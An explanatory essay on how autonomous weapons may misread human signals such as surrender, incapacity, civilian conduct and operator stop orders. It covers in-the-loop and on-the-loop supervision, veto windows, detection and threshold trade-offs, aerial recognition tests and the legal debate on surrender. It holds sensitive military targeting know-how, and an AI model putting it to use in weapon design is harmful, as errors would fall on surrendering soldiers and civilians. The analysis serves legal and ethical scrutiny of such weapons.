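# How autonomous weapons can misread human signals: operators, civilians and supervision "on the loop"

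## What are autonomous weapons, supervision "on the loop" and human signals?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. It works from sensor data, such as a camera image, a radar echo or the heat of an engine. Its software compares the data with a target profile, the set of features that the weapon treats as a target, and a match can trigger an attack. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. Most older ones attack missiles, radars and ships or, in the case of landmines, whatever treads on them. Newer designs, especially drones with image-recognition software, can search for targets in places where people live, work and fight.

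A human signal is anything a person does, says, wears or sends that ought to change an autonomous weapon's behaviour, whether or not the person meant it as a message. For example, a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, a farmer walks across a field with a hoe, or an operator some kilometres away orders the weapon to stop. An operator is the person who sets the weapon's task and limits, launches it or sends it commands. A weapon misreads a signal when it fails to register one, or registers one that nobody gave.

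"Misread" is a loose word for what autonomous weapons do with human signals. As *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) argues, machines execute processes and do not make decisions in any sense that matters to ethics or law.

### Selecting and attacking

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy usually called Directive 3000.09, gives the most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon system. It is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, has used a definition with almost the same core since 2021, describing weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention".

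Both definitions rest on two functions, selecting and attacking targets, and neither mentions artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood call this the standard view and say it is too broad. It covers landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radar emissions. Read literally, it might even cover a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and posts messages at them. Narrower definitions also have problems. The British defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent, which allowed it to say that it neither had nor planned any autonomous weapons.

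The broad definition works better for studying misread signals, because even an unsophisticated weapon can kill someone who is trying to surrender. Lundgren and Wood also propose a small but useful change, which is to define the weapon by what it can do "if properly functioning". That way, a drone with a failed camera still counts as an autonomous weapon when it is most likely to make a mistake.

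"Selecting" a target is harder to define. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous, rather than autonomous, if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "tanks of this model" does not, because the weapon would then be choosing which tanks to hit.

The United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons made the same distinction in September 2026, when 128 countries agreed on a text that characterises these weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Before the adoption, the group's chair put two understandings on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The first was that a weapon still fits the characterisation if the system itself determines what to attack within a class of targets. The second was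 that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a drone with an autonomous mode would seem to qualify even when its crew approve every shot. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already included weapons whose target parameters had been set by a person.

The American wording may be about to change. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, reported in March that the Pentagon had last updated the directive in January 2023. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. Lundgren and Wood still quote the 2023 text in a draft dated 3 November, which suggests but does not prove that no public replacement had appeared by then.

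### Consent and veto

The "loop" in phrases such as "human in the loop" is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A person's position relative to this cycle can change without any change to the weapon.

Suppose a drone is circling over a road, searching for military trucks, and a truck that matches its target profile comes into view. With a human in the loop, the drone sends the image to an operator and waits. It attacks if the operator approves, and keeps circling if the operator refuses or is looking at another screen.

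With a human on the loop, the same drone sends the same image with a notice that it is about to attack, and then starts its dive. A supervisor, who may also be the operator, can call off the attack. If the supervisor does nothing, the drone hits the truck.

With the human out of the loop, the drone attacks and nobody can stop it. Its designers may have given it no way to receive a stop order, or it may have flown beyond radio range.

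Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon directive's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. So a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it.

Moving a person from "in the loop" to "on the loop" reverses what happens when that person does not respond, though people often describe the two as more and less human control. With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only if that person approves. With a person on the loop, it attacks unless that person vetoes. If fatigue, a frozen display or nine other drones needing attention at the same moment keep the person from answering, the people in the truck are spared under the first arrangement and killed under the second. An operator who is unsure whether the truck is military can withhold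 approval and wait for a better look, but a supervisor who is equally unsure can prevent the attack only by vetoing it before the drone arrives.

Designers can program an on-the-loop drone to treat a broken radio link as a signal either to break off or to carry on. If it carries on, it becomes an out-of-the-loop weapon at a moment when someone may be trying to stop it.

An operator's consent can also become outdated before the weapon strikes. If the operator approves the attack twelve seconds before impact, the driver may jump out with his hands up eight seconds later. The operator consented to an attack on a moving military truck, but the situation has changed, and unless the operator can also abort the dive, he or she cannot act on the driver's surrender. The Department of Defense directive counts "fire and forget" missiles, which find their own way after launch, as semi-autonomous, provided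 that crews follow procedures that maximise the likelihood that the seeker will find only the targets they selected. It also lets the software of a semi-autonomous weapon find, identify and prioritise potential targets and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps the choice of target. A human in the loop therefore guarantees that a person chose the target, but not that anyone was watching when the target surrendered.

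A supervisor on the loop can stop an attack only during the veto window, the time between when the supervisor can first see an intended attack and the last moment a stop order still works. The directive requires designers of operator-supervised weapons to ensure that operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It does not specify a number of seconds, and the word "unacceptable" allows some damage.

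Under the directive, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these requirements in cases of urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack are exempt, but only if they select and attack materiel, such as incoming missiles. The exemption makes some sense because a missile cannot surrender, but a radar track that looks like a missile may belong to an aircraft with people in it.

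### Signals from operators and from people in the field

Operators send the weapon four kinds of signal. Before launch, they set task limits, which specify the area to search, how long to search and the type of target. Later, they can send commands, for instance to attack a particular truck or to return. Stop orders cancel an attack or shut the weapon down. The fourth signal is silence, whose meaning depends on the arrangement, as the truck example shows. The directive makes task limits binding on designers. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that fit its commander's and operator's intentions, and if it cannot, it must break off or request further input.

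People in the field give a different kind of signal. Some surrender by raising their hands, laying down their weapons or showing a white flag. Some are incapacitated and lie still or crawl. Some wear or display protective markings such as the red cross or red crescent. Most of them, most of the time, are doing everyday things such as driving to market, digging or carrying a child.

Engineers build the channel that carries an operator's signals and define the format of each message in advance. Jamming, delay or a badly designed menu can corrupt a signal, but the operator and the weapon still have a common code. A man holding his hands up to a drone has only a convention between people to rely on, and the drone's sensors detect him as a pattern of light or heat. Often the people a weapon detects are not trying to signal to it at all. An unconscious soldier cannot, and a farmer with a hoe may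 not know that the drone is there.

Field signals also expire, sometimes without any visible change. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a submission to the same UN talks, describes a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but its shape stays the same throughout, and the target profile may contain only that shape.

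### The rules that give these signals their force

Under four rules of the law of war, these signals limit attacks. All four rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

The rule of distinction (Article 48) requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Ordinary conduct matters under this rule because it is often the only evidence of whether someone is a civilian or a combatant.

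Article 41 forbids attacks on a person who is hors de combat, which means out of the fight. This covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or who is unconscious or otherwise unable to defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. The protection lasts only while the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It applies if the attacker recognises the person's condition or, in the circumstances, should recognise it. The second condition is awkward for a weapon with a poor camera, because it depends on what the attacker should have seen.

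Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.

Article 57(2)(b) requires those responsible for an attack that has been ordered or begun to cancel or suspend it "if it becomes apparent" that the objective is not a military one or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. This wording implies that someone is still watching. With a human in the loop, that might be the operator. With a human on the loop, the supervisor may be the only person who can notice these problems, and only until the veto window closes. With humans out of the loop, nobody is watching, and the duty can be carried out only through whatever the designers built into the machine.

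The United States has not joined the Protocol, and neither has Turkey, as it reminded the UN meeting in September. Customary law still binds states outside the Protocol to the rules on distinction and the protection of people hors de combat. All of these duties fall on people and states rather than on weapons, and who is responsible for a breach is a separate question.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking these rules, and it names wounded, sick and surrendering fighters alongside civilians. This is the judgement of an organisation that wants such weapons banned, not a measured error rate. But the people it names are the right ones to worry about, because their protection depends most directly on someone or something noticing a signal.

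### Missed signals and false alarms

A weapon can fail to register a signal that someone gave (a missed signal) or register one that nobody gave (a false alarm). Which error can kill depends on whether the signal is meant to stop an attack or start one.

| Signal | If the weapon misses it | If the weapon registers one that nobody gave |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender, incapacity, protective marking | It attacks a protected person | It spares a fighter, who may fight on |
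| Ordinary civilian conduct | It attacks a civilian | It spares a fighter whom it takes for a civilian |
| Operator's task limit | It attacks outside its area, time or type of target | It ignores targets that it was free to attack |
| Operator's stop order | It completes an attack that a person tried to stop | It abandons an attack that nobody wanted to stop |
| Operator's command to attack | It does nothing | It attacks something that no operator chose |

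People in the field signal only to ask the weapon to hold back, so the deadly error is missing their signal. Operators can order the weapon either to hold back or to attack, so two kinds of error can kill. The weapon can miss a stop order, or it can act on a false attack command that came from interference or from an enemy who had broken into the link.

The death of the farmer with the hoe may involve both a missed signal and a false alarm. The weapon fails to recognize his ordinary conduct, perhaps because it mistakes his hoe for a rifle. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Better recognition of farm work would address the missed signal, and a stricter test for what counts as a rifle would address the false alarm.

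Errors on the side of restraint can also cause harm. An air defence system that registers a stop order nobody sent may let a missile through to a barracks. A weapon that accepts every raised hand as surrender encourages perfidy, the war crime of feigning protected status in order to attack. But reducing these errors makes the weapon more likely to attack people it should spare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon meets 1,000 enemy fighters, of whom 20 are surrendering. On a cautious setting, it misses 5 per cent of surrenders and wrongly sees surrender in 5 per cent of the other fighters, so it kills one surrendering person and lets 49 active fighters go. Its commander receives many complaints about the 49 and asks for a stricter test of surrender. False alarms fall to 1 per cent, or about ten fighters, but misses rise to 20 per cent, and the weapon kills four surrendering people.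 Because surrender is rare, false alarms will usually outnumber misses, although they look less harmful, and the pressure to adjust the weapon will tend to be towards reducing them.

The Department of Defense directive explicitly allows a trade-off of this sort. It calls on designers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, and specifies that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never attacking. It defines a failure as a loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended or designed. A drone built without any means of detecting surrender can therefore kill a surrendering soldier while every component works to specification. It may have made no error by the standard of its design, even though it missed the soldier's signal.

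## How does a weapon turn what a person does into a decision to attack?

A soldier at the edge of a wood drops his rifle and raises his hands while an armed drone circles 100 metres above him. Whether raising his hands makes any difference depends on how the drone processes the scene. A sensor records it. Software finds the people in it, follows each of them from frame to frame, classifies what they are doing and compares the result with the target profile. If the match scores above a threshold, the drone attacks. A landmine uses almost none of these steps because its pressure plate serves as sensor, profile and threshold. A drone designed to attack vehicles may have no software for classifying behaviour.

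Ukrainian investigators have recovered hardware of this kind. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times. The wreckage contained a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026).

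### From sensor to attack

A colour camera records three numbers for every pixel, for red, green and blue, while a thermal camera records one, for heat. The thermal camera works in the dark but doesn't record colour, so a red cross on an ambulance shows up only if the paint gives off more or less heat than the metal around it. Smoke can completely hide a gesture from a colour camera. Thermal cameras can see through some smoke, though armies also make smoke that blocks them.

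The higher a drone flies, the less detail its camera captures of a person. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) uses HIT-UAV, a public collection of thermal images that drones took from heights of 60 to 130 metres. The median pedestrian in these images fills a box 12 pixels wide and 19 high, and the smallest fill about 4 by 12. At the median size, a raised arm would be perhaps two pixels wide.

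Flying lower only partly helps. *Alt-UAV* (Ryu, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a study of drones that search for objects described in words, found that buildings and trees block the view from low altitude. But a drone that stays high and flies towards its target ends up directly above it, where the cameras often miss it. A surrender is also hard to see from overhead, because arms held straight up point at the lens and almost merge with the head and shoulders.

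Detection software then draws a box around each region that probably contains a person or a vehicle, and discards the rest of the image. The later steps don't consider anyone it fails to box. A person it misses may be safe if the weapon attacks only people, but not if he is surrendering next to a truck that is the target. Many detectors are trained on photographs taken at ground level, and they perform worse on images taken from above. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ten years of research, reports that one leading detector's performance fell by 50 per cent on aerial images and another's by 30 per cent. In low-resolution thermal images, warm pavement and leftover heat from vehicles can resemble a pedestrian.

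Tracking software joins the boxes from successive frames into a path for each person. It is most likely to go wrong when people cross or drop out of sight. For *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026), researchers filmed cadets acting as wounded soldiers. Their software swapped identities when two cadets overlapped or one left the picture and came back, and the researchers had to match the boxes up again. A weapon that made the same swap could attribute one man's raised hands to the man beside him, who is still shooting.

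*A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) points out that if software keeps using the box it drew around a face after the face has moved, it analyses whatever now occupies that patch of the image. The drone in that study therefore rejects any detection more than 0.35 seconds old. Recognising the same person across different sensors is harder still. In *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026), software had to match people filmed from a drone with the same people filmed from the ground. Its top-ranked match was correct 36 per cent of the time with the drone at 10 metres, and 16 per cent at 15 metres.

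Next, a classifier labels what the person is doing, from a single frame or a short clip. Ahmad and colleagues used clips because limping, crawling and collapsing can look much the same in a still image. But a clip may be too short to show the whole signal. A man may need ten seconds to lay down his rifle, step away from it and raise his hands. A five-second clip that ends too early shows only a man bending over a rifle. *UAV (UNMANNED AERIAL VEHICLES)*, a review by Rahman, Kamal and colleagues (2024), describes ERA, an older collection of five-second drone videos. The best network labelled 62.3 per cent of the events in ERA correctly, but it worked from single frames and so made no use of movement.

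The software then compares this output with the target profile and ignores anything the profile leaves out. The classifier may have correctly labelled the soldier as a man with raised hands, but he still matches a profile that specifies only a person in enemy uniform inside a certain area. The categories can also be too broad for any profile to separate military targets from civilian objects. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) puts civilian cars and battle tanks into a single category, "vehicle", in order to test models trained on civilian images. A weapon using only that output could not distinguish a tank from a van, and the paper accepts that a human operator would have to judge how threatening each vehicle was.

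A threshold turns each score into a yes or a no. A weapon that takes account of surrender needs at least two thresholds. Raising the score needed to count someone as a target makes the weapon attack less, while raising the score needed to count someone as surrendering makes it attack more. Engineers may also smooth the decision over time so that it doesn't switch rapidly back and forth. The gesture-controlled drone, which obeys only one enrolled person, accepts a face once its similarity score reaches 0.55 and drops it only after three frames in a row below 0.45. A weapon with similar smoothing would be steadier, but slower to detect that a fighter had just put his hands up.

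The weapon's image of a person keeps changing after the attack begins. For *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) filmed a walker on a trail from four heights. The detection method that worked best at 117 metres cut each image into small tiles. It found the walker in 92 per cent of samples at that height and in 4 per cent at 9 metres, probably because a person that close no longer fits into a tile. A weapon tuned to find people from its search height might therefore perform worst in the last moments of its dive, when a surrendering soldier would be largest in the image.

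### Fixed categories and confidence scores

A classifier can return only the categories its makers gave it. During training, engineers show it many images with labels from a fixed list, and it learns to give any image a score for each item on the list. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) uses KIIT-MiTA, a collection of military drone images with seven categories. A detector trained on this collection can assign an object to one of the seven or treat it as background, but it cannot mark the object as something else that needs another look unless somebody builds in that option.

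The ATRACT study shows how much a classifier's output depends on its list of categories. Of the six categories, arm injury, head injury, limping and collapsing count as injured, while running and crawling count as uninjured. Counting crawling as uninjured makes sense for cadets who crawl as soldiers do under fire. But a soldier with a shattered leg may also crawl, and the classifier could at best label him "crawling", which means uninjured. Surrender is not on the list. The network's main clue to a head injury was a hand raised to the head, so it might well give that label to a man putting his hands up. Such mistakes delay the medics ATRACT is meant to help, but in a weapon they could get someone killed.

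The classifier also gives each category a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, which is easily mistaken for the probability that the classifier is right. In many classifiers the last step, called softmax, raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each category's raw score, then divides each result by the total so that they add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image of a medic carrying a folded stretcher gets raw scores of 2 for "rifleman", 0 for "unarmed person" and −1 for "vehicle". Softmax gives "rifleman" a confidence of 0.84. Now subtract 5 from all three raw scores, as might happen with an image that resembles nothing in the training set. The confidence is still 0.84, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. A high confidence therefore means that one category fits better than the others on the list, even if they all fit badly.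 Some detectors score each category separately and avoid this problem, but their scores also depend on the training images.

Engineers can calibrate the scores, which means adjusting them until detections with a score of 0.8 are right about eight times in ten. The adjustment holds only for images like those they used to make it. When Zhang and Su swapped the backgrounds in thermal images of people, the detector's confidence changed although the people had not. They also found that a standard calibration method made the scores less reliable for tiny figures. The method counts a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true one by at least half, and on a figure four pixels wide, a shift of two pixels is enough to fail. As a result, it lowered the detector's confidence in detections that were almost on target. Zhang and Su's replacement measure reduced the error, and a further correction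 after training reduced it again. Calibration is therefore worth doing, but it cannot supply information about a battlefield that the training images did not cover.

All copies of a weapon normally run the same software, so they share its flaws. If 100 tired soldiers each misjudge 2 per cent of the people they meet, their mistakes will be scattered, and a comrade may notice one. But if a classifier misjudges 2 per cent of people because it takes a certain grey winter coat for a uniform, every drone in the fleet will tend to make that mistake about every person in that coat. Having a second drone confirm the target adds little, because it may have a better angle but it has the same flaw. Buying from another manufacturer may not help much either, because its model may have been trained on the same data. Almost all the models that Liezenga and colleagues tested were trained on the same public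 collection of everyday photographs, MS COCO. The advantage of identical software is that one update can correct the whole fleet, if someone has noticed the mistake.

### Recent tests from the air

The published tests measure either whether software can find people from the heights at which drones search, or whether it can recognise from much closer what people are doing.

Venkat and Anjali used public thermal images and their own colour footage for person detection. They counted a person in the footage as found if they were among the 16 strongest candidates in the frame, which is a lenient test for a weapon that must select one. Liezenga and colleagues ran eight families of detectors, none trained on military images, on 3,316 frames of tanks, cars and people filmed in France and Norway. They measured average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections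 are false and how accurately it draws boxes around the objects. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent.

In *UAV-OVO*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained video classifiers to recognise 155 everyday actions filmed with the camera tilted less than 30 degrees downwards. They tested the classifiers on the same actions filmed at similar angles, and then with the camera tilted more than 40 degrees. Most of their videos come from a collection that drones filmed at heights of 2 to 8 metres, according to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues.

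| Task | Sensor and height | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find people (Venkat and Anjali) | Thermal, 60–130 m | 54.5% found, with about one false detection every seven frames |
| Find a person in red walking on pale gravel (Venkat and Anjali) | Colour, 117 m | Up to 92% of samples |
| Find a person in earth tones keeping still (Venkat and Anjali) | Colour, 60–117 m | 0–7.5% of samples |
| Find people and vehicles on a military site (Liezenga and colleagues) | Drone camera | Average precision of 27% at best |
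| Name one of 155 actions (Xia and colleagues) | Colour video, mostly 2–8 m | 66% at familiar angles, 34% at steeper ones |
| Name one of six acted behaviours (Ahmad and colleagues) | Colour video from a small drone | 71% from video alone, 86% with sensors on the body |

The result for the person keeping still is the most worrying in the table, because a wounded soldier in camouflage would look much the same. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one person at one site, with 44 to 64 samples at each height. A bright vest raised the best result to 95 per cent at 60 metres and 100 per cent at 90 metres, but only to 33 per cent at 117 metres. Venkat and Anjali say they cannot separate the effects of clothing, pose, height and cover.

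The ATRACT percentages need even more caution. Nearly all of them are multiples of one seventh, which suggests a test set so small that one clip could change a result by 14 percentage points. The extra accuracy also came from heart rate, breathing and posture sensors strapped to the cadets' chests, and a weapon will not have that data for enemy soldiers.

In tests by Xia and colleagues, viewing angle alone halved accuracy, and their method for correcting this reached only 36 per cent at the steep angles. None of these action tests took place from anywhere near 100 metres. *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026) puts the practical range for gestures at up to 12 metres with its camera, and less among trees. Better lenses would extend that range, and an armed force can afford them. Still, software that can find a man from 100 metres may not be able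 to recognise what he is doing with his hands.

### How tests differ from combat

Frames that a drone records a second apart are almost identical. Some test scores are too high because researchers put one such frame in the training set and the next in the test set, so the software is partly tested on what it has already learned. When Venkat and Anjali kept whole blocks of recording out of the training data, the share of people that their small detector found fell from 32.7 to 12.3 per cent. They call this comparison exploratory, and other differences between the two tests may explain some of the drop.

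Detection is harder still in real operations. Venkat and Anjali recount how the researchers Manzini and Murphy tested a detector on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker, after it had found 84 per cent of the people in a standard set of mountain images. It produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

Nobody in that search was trying to deceive the software, but in war people wear camouflage, hide under nets and learn what the other side's drones respond to. The scripted actions of healthy cadets on a clear day also leave out smoke, mud, panic and most of the physical effects of injury. Conditions can also change during a war. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) give the example of armies changing their uniforms, which would make a classifier less accurate even if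 the weapon had no fault.

Some failures never appear in testing. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a hypothetical infrared sensor whose software mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for people. Soldiers can watch for faults that testing has revealed, but they would have no reason to suspect this one until after the shooting. The article also describes a real product demonstration in 2020, in which software that supposedly distinguished military from civilian vehicles marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

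Better training data should narrow the gap. Liezenga and colleagues raised one detector's average precision on aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1 per cent by training it further on civilian drone images, and they expect more improvement from military images, which are becoming plentiful. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine. A weapon trained on such footage may well outperform everything in the table at finding vehicles and soldiers, because the footage should be full of them. The benefit for recognising surrender is less certain, because it depends on how many surrenders the drones happened to film and whether anyone labelled them.

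### Setting the threshold

This example again has 1,000 fighters, of whom 20 are surrendering. A weapon's software flags a person as surrendering when a score passes a threshold, and the weapon spares everyone flagged. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of surrenders caught | 90% | 70% |
| Share of other fighters wrongly flagged | 5% | 1% |
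| Surrendering people caught | 18 | 14 |
| Surrendering people missed | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms among the other 980 | 49 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are real | 27% | 59% |

The last row is the number of surrenders correctly flagged divided by the total number of flags, which for the lenient setting is 18 / (18 + 49). A recogniser that detects nine in ten surrenders is therefore wrong in nearly three out of four of its flags, because so few of the people it observes are surrendering. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of surrendering and fighting people, the same recogniser at the same setting would be right in 95 per cent of its flags. A buyer who had seen only that test would reasonably conclude that the weapon was malfunctioning in the field.

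Real proportions can be far more lopsided. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, American Patriot air defence batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks during the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, while aircraft, almost all of them friendly, flew 41,000 sorties. If software had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced 41 false targets against nine real ones. On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery did mistake a British Tornado jet for a missile and killed both crew members.

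On the stricter setting, the weapon hits about 39 more active fighters and kills four more people who are surrendering, or roughly one for every ten additional fighters hit. A commander who asks for this setting sees only part of that tradeoff. A fighter spared by mistake may later fire on the commander's own troops, and someone will report it, but a surrendering soldier killed by the weapon looks like any other dead enemy in the damage report. Article 41 doesn't specify an acceptable ratio between these errors, but someone has to choose one, and the choice may look like a routine software setting.

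The right setting also changes with events. If a unit collapses and 200 of the 1,000 people are surrendering, the lenient threshold correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 40 others, so 82 per cent of its flags are correct. The strict threshold, which the commander chose when surrenders were rare, now misses 60 surrendering people, compared with 20 for the lenient one.

A threshold may also not produce the error rate it was set for. Venkat and Anjali adjusted a standard detector to give one false detection per frame at one mountain location, but it gave up to three at new locations. If a weapon's false alarms about surrender tripled in the same way, a commander who had accepted 49 would get about 150 and have a strong reason to tighten the setting. The weapon's log would record every flag but not the surrenders that the software missed.

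## Can an autonomous weapon recognise surrender or incapacity?

Setting a threshold for surrender assumes that software can recognise surrender. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Robert Sparrow (2015), a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argued that this would be difficult for "perhaps the next several decades". He assumes that autonomous weapons will be able to tell military objects from civilian ones in at least some kinds of warfare, and he sees no reason in principle why a machine could not recognise surrender, since people can. But he thinks surrender is much harder to recognise than a soldier or a tank.

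### Posture, context and intention

Sparrow suggests that a weapon might find an enemy soldier by looking for a patch of heat the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. That rule takes no account of what the soldier is doing. To recognise surrender, the weapon must also detect that he has dropped his rifle, left cover and put his hands up. The published tests from the air support this part of the argument so far. A weapon using the rule could also easily miss a surrender, because a soldier who lays his rifle at his feet and stands there with his hands up is still within half a metre of a firearm and so still matches the rule.

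The signals of surrender also vary between countries and types of military unit, and opposing sides may not share the same conventions. A tank crew that wants to surrender typically turns the turret to the rear, opens the hatches and stands on or beside the tank. A submarine crew can call by underwater telephone, or surface, fly a white flag and come out on deck. Someone who has never learned these conventions can often guess what the crew mean. Sparrow thinks that recognising surrender depends on this ability to work out other people's intentions, and that machines will struggle to match it.

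On his account, surrendering involves three intentions, each building on the one before. A soldier who climbs out of a trench with his hands up intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control. He also intends the enemy to notice this intention. Finally, he intends to make it so plain that an enemy who failed to notice it would be negligent or unreasonable. A soldier who privately decides to give up but stays in the trench has not surrendered. Nor has one who briefly raises a hand behind a bush, because nobody could blame the enemy for missing it.

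Sparrow includes the third intention because he regards surrender as a performative act, one that people perform by declaring it, much as they make a promise by saying "I promise". If the soldier means to stop fighting, his signal immediately turns him from a legitimate target into someone nobody may attack. Such a large change in status requires a declaration that the other side cannot reasonably overlook.

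### Feigned surrender and the problem of prisoners

Raised hands can also be a perfidious trick, and soldiers may sometimes legitimately fire on people who appear to be surrendering, if they have good reason to think the surrender is fake. Sparrow therefore wants a weapon to judge whether a surrender is sincere as well as whether it has taken place. Enemy soldiers could easily exploit a weapon that cannot do this by putting their hands up whenever it came near and picking up their rifles when it left. Unless the weapon recorded or transmitted what happened, the side that deployed it might never find out.

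Suppose a weapon breaks off its attack on a squad with raised hands, and the squad immediately opens fire. Sparrow accepts that software could probably register this as perfidy. It is harder to judge what the weapon should do if the same squad later raises its hands again. To justify an attack, it would need strong grounds for concluding that both surrenders were pretences. One man may have opened fire against the wishes of the others, who now want to give up. Soldiers can also play for time without committing perfidy, for example by ceasing fire when a stronger enemy appears, in the hope that it will ignore them.

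A soldier who approaches someone feigning surrender may be killed by a hidden grenade, whereas the loss of a drone is only financial. An army could therefore have its drones treat apparent surrenders as real more often than it could ask its soldiers to. It may not want to, though, because fighters who can stop an attack just by raising their hands will soon return to attacking others.

Most drones cannot search a prisoner or guard him overnight after he surrenders. If no troops are close enough to take him into custody, Sparrow thinks the prisoner would be within his rights to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Soldiers who knew this could surrender to machines whenever it suited them. The other side might respond by treating every surrender to a machine as a trick, which Sparrow says would be disastrous.

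The military ethicist Stephen Coleman argues that soldiers can surrender only if the enemy has a unit there that can accept their surrender and take control of them. If so, a drone on its own would have no surrenders to recognise. But Sparrow argues that if people could not surrender to a weapon, an army should not send it out to hunt for targets by itself, because the law of war forbids orders to give "no quarter", meaning to leave no survivors.

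The longer a weapon operates by itself, the more it matters whether it can recognise surrender. Sparrow compares a weapon on a "tight leash" to a torpedo. The crew check that the enemy ship has not surrendered before they fire, and if it surrenders while the torpedo is on its way, the sinking is a tragedy but not a war crime. The American Mk 48 torpedo may run for as long as forty minutes at maximum range. A weapon on a "long leash" patrols a wide area and attacks targets that nobody had seen when it was launched. No person has checked whether any particular target has surrendered, so unless the weapon can check, it attacks without any check having been made.

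### What the law asks for

Nathan Wood, who leads a research group on military technology and ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, responds in the *Texas National Security Review* that such criticism of autonomous weapons misreads the law. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026), he argues that because Article 41 requires a clearly expressed intention to surrender, soldiers must make their surrender understood, and attackers have no duty to work out unexpressed intentions.

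The ICRC's commentary on the treaty lists some recognised ways to surrender: laying down arms and raising one's hands, hoisting a white flag, or saying so. Wood adds that these signals go together with actions that leave the person unable to do harm, such as putting down a rifle. Someone who shouts "I surrender" but keeps fighting is not protected. A weapon would therefore need to detect patterns of behaviour, which Wood thinks machines can do reliably.

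Wood seems to have the better argument about intentions. An automatic door opens for people without representing their wish to go inside, and software might likewise respond correctly to surrender without representing any of the three intentions. The third intention even makes surrender easier to detect, because people who want to be unmistakable tend to exaggerate their gestures. Wood and Sparrow are also answering somewhat different questions. Sparrow discusses only ethics, so he could agree with Wood about what Article 41 requires and still think we owe surrendering soldiers more.

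Wood addresses the variety of signals less convincingly. Sparrow writes that there is no widely agreed way for an aircraft to surrender in air-to-air combat. Wood, citing the ICRC commentary, says that pilots can do it by waggling their wings, although he admits that visual signals are often outdated now that aircraft fight beyond visual range. If two specialists disagree about whether a signal exists, the engineers who write the target profile will have to decide whether the weapon should treat it as surrender. Wood also notes that feigned surrender is perfidy but does not explain how a weapon would detect it.

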